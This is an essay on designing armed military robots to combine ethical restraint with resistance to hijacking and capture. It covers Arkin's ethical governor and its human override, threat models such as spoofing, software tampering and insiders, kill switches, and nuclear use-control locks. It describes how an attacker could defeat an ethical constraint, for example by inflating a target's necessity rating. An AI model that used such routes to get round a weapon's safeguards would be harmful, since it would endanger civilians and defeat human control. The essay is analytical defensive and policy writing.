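# Ethical Restraint and Protection Against Hijacking or Capture in Military Robots

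## The two design aims and the kinds of attack

A military robot is a powered machine, used by an armed force, that senses its surroundings, works out a response and acts on it. Some haul supplies or look for mines, and some carry weapons. Designers of armed robots have two aims. The first is restraint, which means that the robot should hold its fire when firing would be unlawful, refuse unlawful orders and stay under human control. The second is protection, which means that an enemy should not be able to take control of the robot, capture it or turn it on its owners. In *Robots in War*, a survey funded by the US Navy's research office, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) wrote that these aims are in tension and may need a compromise. How much the aims conflict depends on the kind of attack the robot faces.

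A tracked ground robot armed with a machine gun might be standing alone on a road outside a village at dusk, two kilometres from the nearest friendly soldiers. Four people come out of the houses and walk towards it, one carrying an iron bar. They may be curious, they may want the battery, or they may intend to load the robot onto a truck and hand it to the other side. The robot's camera would show much the same picture in each case until late in the encounter.

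Restraint requires the robot not to shoot. Nobody has attacked anyone, the robot has no life to lose, and as far as anyone can tell, the four are civilians. Protection requires it to keep them from getting hold of it. It could sound a warning, back away, call for help, lock or erase its data or, if its designers allowed it, open fire. Most of these responses hurt nobody, so the two aims conflict only over opening fire. Milder responses can still provoke the attack they are meant to prevent, for example if the robot swings its gun round or drives at people. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) found in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* that American law lets people defend themselves against a robot they perceive as a threat, even if it could never have harmed them. They studied robots in public places, and different law applies in a war zone, but frightened people with an iron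 bar are likely to behave the same way in both.

### Remote-controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous operation

Who makes the decision on that road depends on how the designers divided the work between the machine and a person. Under remote control, a person watches the video, steers and shoots, and the robot carries out any command that arrives over the radio link. A semi-autonomous robot does part of the job itself, such as driving to a point on the map, avoiding ditches and keeping a moving figure in the centre of the picture, while a person chooses the target and gives the order to fire. An autonomous robot, once switched on, can do at least some tasks for some time without further commands.

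In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, the longer report behind their survey, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) reserved the word "robot" for machines that make at least some decisions themselves. This includes a Predator drone, which handles some of its own navigation, but not a child's remote-controlled car. Everyday military usage is looser. Applying the labels to functions rather than whole machines also helps, because the robot on the road may drive itself and still need a person for every shot. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) takes this approach, covering autonomous and semi-autonomous functions even in armed platforms that a person operates remotely.

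For weapons, the function that matters most is choosing a target and attacking it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator, as quoted in Human Rights Watch's (2023) review of the policy. This definition covers a good deal of old equipment. The examples in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) include the guns that most navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and many loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The American wording may also have changed since 2023. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential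 memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy.

One arrangement between full remote control and full autonomy is supervision, in which the machine starts an action and a person watches and can stop it. A June 2026 Bloomberg story, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reported that revised American targeting doctrine describes supervision as a future arrangement. In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

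This division of work also determines what an enemy has to attack. With remote control, restraint comes from the operator's judgement, which reaches the robot over a link that an enemy can try to cut or take over. An autonomous robot can do without the link, but then its restraint has to be in the software. Lin and colleagues noted a related risk if such a robot falls into the wrong hands. It would lack the weak spot of earlier weapons, which needed a human operator whom an opponent could target.

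### The rules an ethical constraint encodes

An ethically constrained robot is one whose software blocks actions that break the laws of war, the robot's rules of engagement or some other set moral limit. Lin and colleagues proposed that such a robot should commit fewer unlawful acts than human soldiers do, a standard that does not require perfect moral judgement. The software is an additional safeguard and does not relieve anyone of their legal duties. In its summary of the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense put the obligation to follow the law of war on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon.

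The most basic rule is distinction, which allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most states but not the United States have joined, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The four people on the road are a hard case because whether they are taking a direct part depends on their purpose, which a camera cannot record. A villager who carries off the robot for the enemy may well be taking a direct part, while one who wants to sell the battery probably is not.

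Lin and colleagues imagined a robot entering a building known to harbour terrorists, where a girl chasing a ball runs straight at it. A soldier full of adrenaline might shoot her. They thought a robot would be less likely to, because it would not overreact out of fear, and they saw no obvious reason to demand more of robots than of soldiers. But fear is only one cause of such mistakes. A robot that cannot tell a running child from a charging attacker will still make them, and some experts they cited doubt that machines can distinguish insurgents from civilians at all when the insurgents dress as civilians.

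Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but the law sets no numerical limit. Lin and colleagues asked whether killing one high-ranking fighter could justify the deaths of five civilians or ten million dollars of unnecessary damage, and observed that a robot may need specific numbers to apply the rule. A programmer who chooses such a number makes a moral decision that the treaties left to commanders.

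Fighters who have surrendered, or whose wounds have put them out of action, are also protected as long as they do not go on fighting or try to escape. The robot has to assess a person's condition and behaviour as well as their identity, because a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds.

Rules of engagement are a military command's own orders about when and how its forces may use force on a particular mission. They can be stricter than the law but not looser. A patrol might have orders to fire only if someone fires on it first, which would settle the case on the road unless someone started shooting. Because these rules change from mission to mission, someone must be able to load new ones into the robot, and anyone who gains that ability can also loosen the rules.

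### Hijacking, capture and hardening

Hijacking means that an adversary gains control of a robot's behaviour while it operates. Capture means that an adversary gains physical possession of it. Either can happen without the other. The four villagers could get the robot onto a truck without knowing how to command it, and a hijacker may never come near the machine. The adversary may then repurpose the robot, which means putting it, its parts or its software to their own use, including by copying them. Lin and colleagues expected other countries to duplicate military robots eventually, especially if they could obtain an intact one.

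Jamming blocks a robot's radio or navigation signals. The robot then loses contact with its operator, or loses track of where it is, and falls back on its lost-link behaviour, which its makers programmed for that situation. Spoofing feeds the robot false signals that it accepts as real. Unlike jamming, which the robot can often detect, spoofing done well gives it no indication that anything is wrong.

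Hardening means designing a robot so that it is difficult to take over, open up or use after capture. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires anti-tamper mechanisms (which stop someone who holds a device from reading or changing what is inside) and cybersecurity, both matched to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could do. The directive's 2012 edition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, already listed jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyber attack as causes of failure, along with coding errors and human error.

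### Four kinds of access

*War of 2050* (Kott, Alberts and Wang, 2015) reports on a workshop where more than thirty technologists, scientists, military professionals and futurists tried to picture a future battlefield. The participants expected robots to be valuable targets, open to physical capture and to attacks on their information, processing and communications. Insiders are a further threat because they can attack without breaking in. The danger to an ethical constraint depends on how far into the system an attacker can reach.

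An attacker who has access only to a robot's signals never touches its code. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical robot as three layers: perception turns sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings, navigation and planning choose a path, and control moves the motors. False sensor signals enter at the perception layer, and the later layers then work correctly from a false picture. In the paper's civilian example, Tesla cars sped up by 50 miles per hour because a camera misread an altered speed limit sign. An ethical constraint can fail in the same way. It still applies the rule against shooting civilians, but the robot no longer recognizes the people in front of it as civilians. Forged orders are less of a problem for the constraint because it checks them like any other orders.

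Access to software is more serious, because the attacker can change the rules themselves or the part of the program that applies them. This can happen before the robot reaches the army, and the 2012 directive included infiltration of the industrial supply chain in its list. How easily an attacker can remove a constraint depends largely on where it sits in the system. In *Safety for UGVs*, a project on unmanned ground vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, a safety monitor completely independent of the vehicle's other systems enforces a set of rules and can slow or stop the vehicle. It could therefore still act if an intruder took over the driving software. However, the engineers built the monitor to protect bystanders and make testing easier, and its independence does not show that it would withstand a deliberate attempt to disable it.

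Someone who captures a robot has time to tamper with it. The ethical constraint works as long as the robot runs its original software, and anti-tamper measures can extend that period. But the captor may not need the software, since a machine gun can be removed from the robot and mounted on a pickup truck, where the constraint has no effect.

The insider has full or partial legitimate authority. Lin and colleagues compared the worry about insiders to the fear that a single rogue officer might be able to launch nuclear weapons. They treated it as a problem of training, procedure and technical safeguards, and found nothing in it unique to robots. Unlike in the other three kinds of attack, passwords and encryption offer no protection, because the insider is entitled to log in. An ethical constraint may therefore be the only safeguard on board that can still stop the insider, unless the insider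 also holds the override, the power to set aside a decision of the robot's ethical software.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker can bring about | Does a constraint in the robot's software still bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Lost contact, false sensor or position data, forged orders | Yes, but it may be judging a false picture |
| Software | Altered rules, data or behaviour | Only if the attacker cannot reach the part that holds the constraint |
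| The machine itself | Removal, dismantling, copying, reuse | Only while the original software runs; never for parts used elsewhere |
| Legitimate authority | Unlawful orders with valid credentials | Yes, unless the insider can override it or change its rules |

### Where the aims agree

Lin and colleagues imagined a commander who orders a robot to attack a house that harbours insurgents. The robot's sensors can see through walls and detect many children inside, so it refuses because it has been instructed to minimise civilian casualties. They discussed this as a problem for military discipline. The robot may have better information, the officer has given what she believes is a legitimate order, and it is unclear who is responsible for what happens next.

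The same refusal seems more welcome if the order came from a hijacker. The constraint checks what an order would do, regardless of who sent it. If an enemy takes over the command link and orders a massacre, perhaps to blame it on the robot's owners, the robot refuses as it refused the commander. In such a case restraint is a form of protection, and the hardening that keeps intruders away from the constraint serves both aims.

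This depends on the constraint being intact, and even then it would not block many of the orders a hijacker might give. The laws of war protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded, but not the owner's soldiers, who are lawful targets for the enemy. The rule of distinction therefore does not forbid a hijacker from turning the robot's gun on the troops that brought it. To block that order, the software needs a separate rule against firing on friendly forces and a reliable way to recognise them. A constraint built only from the laws of war would also allow a hijacker to drive the robot across the lines or film a defensive position with its camera, since neither need harm a civilian.

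The robot may also be wrong about the children, and an army that worries about this will want an officer to be able to override its refusal. An attacker who obtains the officer's credentials can then override it too. The two aims also agree only about orders, and the four people on the road have not sent one. What the robot should do when they reach for it still depends on how much force its designers will allow in defence of a machine.

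## 2006–2009: The laws of war written into a robot's controller

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, opposed letting a robot kill civilians to save itself. He told Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, that "a robot being destroyed means nothing from my perspective". From that premise, he worked out how to write the laws of war into the software that controls an armed robot.

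In 2006 Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to *Communications of the ACM*. He planned to survey soldiers, roboticists and policy makers in the first year, design the system in the second and build a proof of concept in the third. His 2007 technical report ran to 117 pages. In its conclusion, which *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) reproduced, he called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". He then turned the work into a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He hypothesized that intelligent robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can".

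He started with military robots rather than childcare robots, for example, because the law of war already sets out what is acceptable. He admitted that reading a situation correctly is much harder than stating the rule that applies to it.

### Prohibitions and obligations

Take the set of all responses a robot could make to the situations it meets, and call it P. Some of those responses use lethal force. They form a subset, L. Within L is a smaller subset, E, which holds the lethal responses that comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The remaining lethal responses are unethical in Arkin's sense and form the set U. In this simplified notation:

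E ⊆ L ⊆ P, and U = L \ E

For every response ρ that the robot carries out, ρ ∉ U.

If the robot's controller proposes a response in U, the software replaces it with one that does not use lethal force. To sort the responses, the software needs a list of constraints, each a logical statement about the situation that is true or false. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", come only from the rules of engagement. A lethal response may go ahead only if no prohibition is true and at least one obligation is true.

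The second half of that test is unusual because soldiers are often permitted to shoot at a lawful target without being obliged to. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that a robot should fire at a lawful target only when its mission requires the shot, partly because whoever sets an obligation can be held responsible for it. The rule also makes holding fire the default. The software would not have to settle whether the four villagers walking towards the robot on the road are civilians, because no obligation covers people approaching with an iron bar.

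Deleting all of a robot's obligations therefore prevents it from firing, while deleting all of its prohibitions means it will attack whatever its orders describe, subject only to a limit on collateral damage.

### The ethical governor

*Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of university course slides, lists the design's four components. Ethical behaviour control builds limits into the separate behaviours that propose actions. The ethical governor checks each lethal action they propose before the robot can carry it out. The ethical adaptor tightens the limits after something goes wrong, and the responsibility advisor deals with the people in charge.

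Arkin took the word "governor" from the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to regulate their speed. His version sits between the robot's controller and its weapons, and engineers could add it to an existing system. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first gathers evidence from the sensors, the mission data and any outside intelligence. It converts this evidence into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital. Each identification has a certainty score, which must exceed a threshold set before the mission. If the score is too low, the robot must not attack, though it could manoeuvre for a better view.

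Next the governor fetches the active constraints. The laws of war are stored in long-term memory because they rarely change, and the mission's own rules are stored in short-term memory. The governor tests the prohibitions first. One of them applies when the software has identified a target near a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason, so that the robot or its commander can make another plan. If none applies, it still blocks the attack unless it finds an obligation.

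An attack that passes both tests still has to satisfy proportionality. The software takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches through the positions from which the aircraft could release it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage for the rest, and selects the least harmful. If that option would still cause too much harm for the target's importance, the software tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it does not fire.

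The prototype took its numerical limits on collateral damage from a table, based on each target's military necessity rating from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allowed no collateral damage, 2 allowed a low level, 3 and 4 allowed a medium level, and 5 allowed a high level. Arkin's group described these values as purely hypothetical.

### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

The group tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. In one scenario, the aircraft finds a small enemy convoy inside a zone where the aircraft is permitted to attack. A hospital lies to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The targets in the area have a necessity rating of 2.

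The controller proposes an attack. No prohibition applies, and there is an obligation to engage enemy convoys, so the governor selects a bomb that has a 90% chance of success against such a convoy in the invented weapons data. It rejects every release position that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition covers hospitals, and every position that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for this target. It then chooses a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and permits the aircraft to drop the bomb.

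The published procedure stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result, so the governor never compared the bomb with a Hellfire. In the same data, the Hellfire endangered civilians within 20 feet, against 2,000 feet for the bomb. It might have spared the taxi, but it had only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. Arkin wanted to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce harm to civilians as well as avoid aiming at them. The search reduces harm only by choosing among positions for the weapon it has already selected.

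In another scenario, enemy fighters gather in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The group modelled this on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. Humans had made the same decision without the software, so the scenario shows that the governor can match a restrained commander, but not that it would do better.

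Both runs showed that the logic worked when the simulated aircraft was given the facts about which figures were enemy fighters and what each building was. Neither run included fighters dressed as farmers, and nobody fed the sensors false signals or altered the rules. The designers had also made the controller propose an attack on every identified enemy, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

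### Guilt, responsibility and the override

The governor evaluates an attack before it happens. Arkin also proposed an ethical adaptor, which responds to the results afterwards by keeping a running score that he called guilt. The score rises when an attack does more harm than the robot had estimated, and it cannot fall during a mission. As the score passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of some weapons and eventually all of them. After the mission, the adaptor may also tighten the constraints themselves, but Arkin and his co-authors did not want learning to change the rules during a mission. The operator would see an explanation of any change before the next mission.

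The responsibility advisor works before launch. In the prototype, the operator enters their name, military identity number and date of last training, which a server checks. The operator picks a mission that a superior has already approved, then reads and accepts each obligation to use force, followed by any prohibition that has changed since the training. Typing their name at the end makes them responsible for the mission. One of the developers tested the prototype by playing an inexperienced user. The advisor displayed the right warnings for the cemetery and for a second case, in which a helicopter crew was ordered to kill a wounded man. The developers left it to later experiments to determine whether such warnings make operators obey the law more often.

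Arkin and colleagues answered "an unequivocal yes" when they asked whether a robot should refuse an unlawful order. But they also designed a way for a human to overrule the refusal, because they thought a human might need to. They took from Walzer the idea that a statesman facing imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt for it. They thought the robot must never make that choice itself.

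The override reverses the governor's permission to fire:

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Off | The robot can fire |
| Fire | On | The robot cannot fire |

The same signal can therefore release the weapon or stop it, depending on what the governor has just decided. One operator can stop an attack at once, as with an emergency stop, but forcing an attack takes two separate messages, in the right order, from two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. Neither message may come from the robot. The operator must first read an explanation of each rule the attack would break and tick off each one. The system then logs the event and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. From that point the robot counts as an extension of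 the soldier, who takes full responsibility.

Arkin and colleagues wrote that it might be wise to leave the firing override out of the design, so that the system could err only towards not firing.

### A robot that need not survive

The main argument for expecting better conduct from a robot than from a soldier is that a robot does not fear death. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching person is armed may be killed before finding out. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, and courts and the public make allowances for it. A robot has no such plea because it can wait, move closer and accept being shot at until it establishes whether the person is armed, and if it waits too long the army loses only a machine. Arkin and colleagues concluded that a robot can and should value civilian lives above its own existence, but added that nobody could guarantee designers would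 build it that way.

The argument is sound for a robot on its own. It is weaker when friendly soldiers are nearby, because Arkin's robot may fire to protect them, and hesitating can get one of them killed. The robot is then in much the same position as the frightened soldier, though without the fear. The argument also doesn't rule out all civilian deaths. The people in the taxi were at risk because of the convoy's military value, not because of self-preservation.

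Arkin also acknowledged that the loss of a robot might matter to someone else. The army that paid for it is an obvious example. A robot that does not protect itself from destruction may not resist capture either.

### Objections to coding the laws of war

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, disputed the design's basic assumption that a robot can tell whom it may shoot. He argued that sensors might identify a human being but not a civilian. Programmers also have no usable definition of a civilian, since the law defines civilians largely as people who are not fighters. Telling the two apart in a real village requires understanding what people are doing and why, which machines could not do.

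Arkin's group conceded that accurate discrimination was "a major assumption" of their research, but said they believed it would ultimately be possible. Arkin proposed starting with very few, easily recognised situations and forbidding fire in all others. One candidate was returning fire inside a defined zone after checking that the shooter was not a friend. This is reasonable for tanks in a desert, but it excludes most of the places where soldiers kill civilians by mistake, and where a more ethical robot would be most valuable. The certainty threshold does not solve the discrimination problem, because it catches only errors made with low confidence, and a robot that mistakes a farmer for a fighter with high confidence will still meet it.

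Technical progress has weakened some of Sharkey's objections. By 2026, image recognition could find people and vehicles in video far more reliably than anything available in 2009, and newer models could describe in words what the people in a scene were doing. Recognising a person's legal status is still a different task, because two men carrying a tube may be a mortar crew or plumbers. Public evidence is still lacking that any machine makes such judgements in combat as well as trained soldiers do.

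Proportionality raises a separate difficulty because no sensor, however good, can measure it. Sharkey later distinguished the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do least harm from the hard problem of deciding whether the target justifies any harm at all. Arkin's search procedure deals with the easy problem. For the hard one, the prototype looks up a rating that a person has supplied. Arkin could fairly answer that he never meant the robot to make that judgement, and that his design requires a named human to accept responsibility for it before launch. But a commander who judges proportionality during an attack can consider both a school bus that has just appeared and what losing the convoy would mean to the enemy at that moment. With a rating fixed beforehand, the robot can still account for the bus if its sensors detect it, but not for a change in the convoy's value.

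The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned whether a governor of this kind deserves to be called ethical. Laws of war are compromises between states, and rules of engagement are orders that serve a military purpose. A device that enforces both may be lawful and obedient without being moral, and it has no judgement of its own with which to find a rule wrong. Arkin and colleagues had already claimed less than the name suggests. They wanted the robot to enforce one particular morality, the one in the international conventions. For a report on weapons that seems the right ambition, and "legal governor" would have been a more accurate name. (Vanderelst and Winfield's later ethical layer, which scores predicted results against ethical rules, is open to a similar complaint.)

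Matthias had made another objection in 2004, before Arkin's project began. He argued that if a machine learns, its operator can no longer predict what it will do and cannot justly be blamed for it. Arkin and colleagues replied that their ethical components would use explicit rules that a person could read and correct, and would not use learning methods whose results nobody can inspect. This reply does not address the perception software that identifies targets, which today is usually a trained neural network. The robot can therefore apply a readable rule to an identification that nobody can explain.

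### Who may change the rules

The design divides responsibility for the rules among several people. One person writes the rules of engagement, another translates them into code, and each is accountable for their own part. Changing the laws of war in long-term memory requires permission from two people, and only military personnel may run the system. The advisor shows the operator any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training, so it might also expose a careless attempt at tampering.

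These safeguards depend on everyone involved belonging to the same army and fearing the same courts. When the interviewer for Fondazione Bassetti suggested that users would be tempted to switch the limits off, Arkin agreed that they could, just as a commander can order troops to do something unethical. He was "less concerned" about this because responsibility would be clear, and deploying a robot after someone had deliberately removed the laws of war from it would be a war crime. The threat of prosecution may deter an officer with a career to lose, but it offers little protection against an enemy who has taken over the robot and expects never to face a tribunal. The automatic report to military lawyers also helps only while the robot still reports to its owners.

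Override messages must come from outside the robot, which gives some protection against capture, because a captor with only the machine could not force it to fire as long as its software was intact. The design did not address how to keep the software intact. An intruder might not need to alter the laws of war stored in the robot. The two-person rule for changes covers long-term memory, but a target's necessity rating is part of the mission. Raising the convoy's rating from 2 to 5 would make the governor accept a high level of collateral damage. The hospital would stay off limits because a separate prohibition covers it, but the families in the apartment building would lose the limit that had protected them.

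## 2008–2009: Holding fire, avoiding capture and the problem of the off switch

Lin, Bekey and Abney took up Arkin's point that a robot has no instinct of self-preservation, and asked what an army would give up by building robots without one. Military robots then cost from $100,000 to several million dollars each. Lin and colleagues questioned whether it was practical to leave such an expensive machine unable to protect itself from a civilian who threatened to destroy it. Money is the weaker part of their argument, because an army can budget for broken robots as it does for broken trucks, and few people would want it to kill a civilian to save a robot or a truck.

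Capture is more serious, because people can trap a ground robot and take it away whole, whereas an enemy usually has to damage a tank or an aircraft badly to get it. Lin and colleagues thought that a robot able to defend itself would be better at escaping capture and hacking, but that a tendency to hold fire would be a major safeguard against killing civilians by mistake. They did not say how to compromise between the two.

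The 2008 report leans towards restraint in its suggestions for robots that cannot tell civilians from fighters. Designers could leave out any self-defence mechanism, or arm the robot only with non-lethal weapons until it proves reliable. The report also discusses a proposal by John Canning, of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, to let robots shoot at weapons but not at the people holding them. Sharkey objected that a robot might mistake a child's ice cream cone for a gun. The proposal also would not protect a robot from captors who bring no weapons, such as the four villagers on the road, who have only an iron bar.

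Another suggestion was to have armed robots guard marked zones where everyone knows that the army will treat trespassers as enemies, much as guard dogs protect property. Lin and colleagues added that such a zone would need safeguards to keep out a child who wandered in. A fence would certainly reduce the number of civilians who come near the robot, but it would not change the legal status of anyone who climbed over it.

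### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose an army keeps armed robots at roadside posts, and over a year 1,000 people walk up to one of them, each on a separate occasion. Of these, 980 are civilians who mean no harm and 20 have come to take the robot. Each of the 20 will get away with one robot unless the robot shoots. These figures are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
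| N | Civilians who approach | 980 |
| f | Share of those civilians the robot wrongly kills | 1% |
| A | Would-be captors who approach | 20 |
| s | Share of captors the robot stops | 90% |
| r | Chance that the enemy puts a captured robot to hostile use | 0.4 or 0.05 |
| H | Deaths caused by each robot reused in this way | 2 |

Letting the robots shoot in self-defence saves lives on balance only if:

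A·s·r·H > N·f

The robots stop 18 of the 20 captors and wrongly kill 9.8 civilians. If r is 0.4, shooting prevents 18 × 0.4 × 2 = 14.4 deaths, more than the number of civilians killed. If r is 0.05, it prevents only 1.8. Deaths prevented equal civilians killed when r is about 0.27.

The robots' aim and judgement are the same in both cases, and only their usefulness to the enemy after capture differs. An army that can make its captured robots useless therefore has much less reason to let them shoot, so hardening supports restraint in this respect.

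The result also depends on the other figures. Because 49 civilians approach for every captor, raising the error rate from 1% to 1.5% eliminates the gain at r = 0.4. Even at 1%, about a third of the people the robots stop or kill are civilians. If the captors work in groups of four and take one robot per group, they threaten only five robots, and the deaths prevented fall from 14.4 to 3.6.

The calculation leaves out the captors' own lives. If the robots kill the 18 captors they stop, they kill nearly 28 people to save about 14. H counts only deaths caused by the captured robot itself. Including what the enemy gains by copying the machine would strengthen the case for shooting. But the deaths of ten civilians may turn a village against the army, and captors may start bringing children with them. The calculation also compares shooting only with doing nothing, although the robot could back away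 or call for help. In addition, shooting may save soldiers while wrongly killing civilians.

Even a complete calculation would not make the shooting lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) restates the rule of distinction, which limits operations to military targets. A woman who walks up to a robot does not become a military target because a policy of shooting people like her would save two soldiers next month. Proportionality would not justify the shooting either, because it applies to incidental harm, and the robot in this example aims at the civilians themselves.

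The law tolerates honest mistakes, and no treaty prohibits an error rate of 1%. But attackers must do what is feasible to check whom they are shooting at, and a robot that can wait before firing can check more thoroughly than a frightened sentry. A commander who knows that 98 of every 100 people who approach are harmless also has good reason to doubt that any given one is an enemy.

### When an army may use force to keep a robot

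The term "self-defence" is misleading when a robot shoots to avoid capture. In law, people and states can defend themselves, but in this case an army is using force to keep its property. Whether the army may do so depends on who is taking the robot.

Enemy fighters are the simplest case. The army may attack them whether or not they are near the robot, subject to the usual limits on harming bystanders and fighters who have surrendered or are out of action.

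For civilians, the question is whether they are taking a direct part in hostilities. The Red Cross's non-binding guidance, written by its legal adviser Nils Melzer, sets out three tests, all of which an act must meet. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* summarises two of them. The act must be likely to harm the opposing side's military operations or capacity, or to harm protected people or property, and it must cause that harm directly, in one step. The third test, which the guidance calls belligerent nexus, is that the act must be designed to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another.

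A civilian who seizes an armed robot for the enemy probably meets all three tests. Under the guidance, taking control of an army's equipment can count as military harm, and the army loses the robot as soon as someone takes it. A villager who wants to sell the battery does not meet the nexus test, even though his theft harms the army just as much. The nexus test depends on the evident purpose of the act, so soldiers could rely on signs such as an armed escort or a truck heading for enemy lines. On the road at dusk there may be no such signs, and soldiers following the guidance would then give the person the benefit of the doubt.

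Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose protection only while the act lasts, including the journey there and back. Soldiers could fire on people driving the robot away to the enemy, but not on the same people at home a week later, unless they had joined an armed group. A mechanic who later repairs the robot in a workshop is probably not taking a direct part, since the guidance treats even assembling a bomb in a workshop as too remote from the harm.

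The United States does not follow this guidance. In *Totality of the Circumstances*, Krebsbach (2017) contrasted it with the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which calls for weighing the circumstances of each case together, including how much an act contributes to the enemy's ability to fight. The mechanic could therefore be at greater risk under the American approach.

The guidance also says that soldiers should use no more force than they need, even against someone who has lost protection. Soldiers who can safely arrest four unarmed people should not shoot them. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who took part in the expert meetings behind the guidance, rejected this part as legally wrong. A robot alone on a road cannot arrest anyone, but it may be able to lock its wheels and delay its captors until soldiers arrive.

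Soldiers have to act more like police officers when they face ordinary thieves. The United Nations' 1990 principles on the use of firearms allow police to shoot at people essentially only to protect life. American rules for military guards, which mainly cover guard duty rather than combat, go further and permit deadly force to prevent the theft of "inherently dangerous" property, such as weapons and explosives that would put lives at imminent risk in the wrong hands. An armed robot would fit that description if anyone could fire it, but less well if it locked its gun when stolen. Making the robot useless to a thief therefore weakens both the legal and the numerical case for shooting.

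### What an off switch turns off

If an army can seldom shoot to prevent a robot's capture, it needs another way to stop the captor from using it. One option is a kill switch, which disables the robot remotely or automatically. A kill switch could also protect an army's own soldiers when a robot malfunctions. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned, killing nine South African soldiers and wounding 14. According to early reports in April 2008, armed American robots in Iraq had pointed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. Later reports contradicted this but described malfunctions during development and testing.

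Lin and colleagues pointed out that a person watching from a distance can use a kill switch only after something has gone wrong, and by then the robot may already have killed someone. The problem is worse when machines act quickly. Lin and colleagues cited the 2003 blackout in the eastern United States, in which computers shut down one part of the power grid after another and left people almost no time to intervene.

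Lin and colleagues also objected that an automatic kill switch could be a key vulnerability, because an opponent who learned to trigger it could disable the robot when its owners most needed it. Although they did not make this connection, the switch could also make capture easier, because a stopped robot cannot drive away.

How much an enemy gains by triggering the switch depends on what it turns off. Lin and colleagues mentioned a version that disables only the robot's autonomous functions. A designer could also make the switch lock the gun and erase the stored data but leave the motors running, so the robot could still drive home. An enemy who triggered that version would disarm the robot but would still have to catch it. But this version gives less protection against a malfunctioning robot running someone over.

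### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons had raised the same problem decades earlier. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the American political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma. Leaders want a nuclear weapon to always work when they order its use and never work without that order. A lock that stops a thief can also stop the crew if the code fails to arrive, and removing the lock makes the weapon easier for both to use.

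Use control means the devices and procedures that let only authorised people use a weapon. The best-known device is the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, in some cases with only a few American guards. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for these weapons in 1962. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, so a thief cannot keep guessing. The locks let the United States station weapons with its allies without giving those allies the ability to use them.

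The American armed services struck the balance differently. The Navy did not put such locks on its submarine missiles during the Cold War, because a submerged crew might not receive the code, and relied instead on procedures that required several people to act together. Bruce Blair, a former Air Force missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch, which would have meant the locks gave almost no protection. The Air Force denied his claim about the code.

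Codes would be harder to manage for robots than for nuclear weapons, because an army might have thousands of robots, and junior officers would need the codes to work within seconds, many times a day. But designers can accept stricter locks on a robot than on a rifle, since a soldier whose rifle fails may die, while a robot that fails to start is a nuisance. The exception is when soldiers depend on the robot's fire for their own protection.

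### Kill switches in exported weapons

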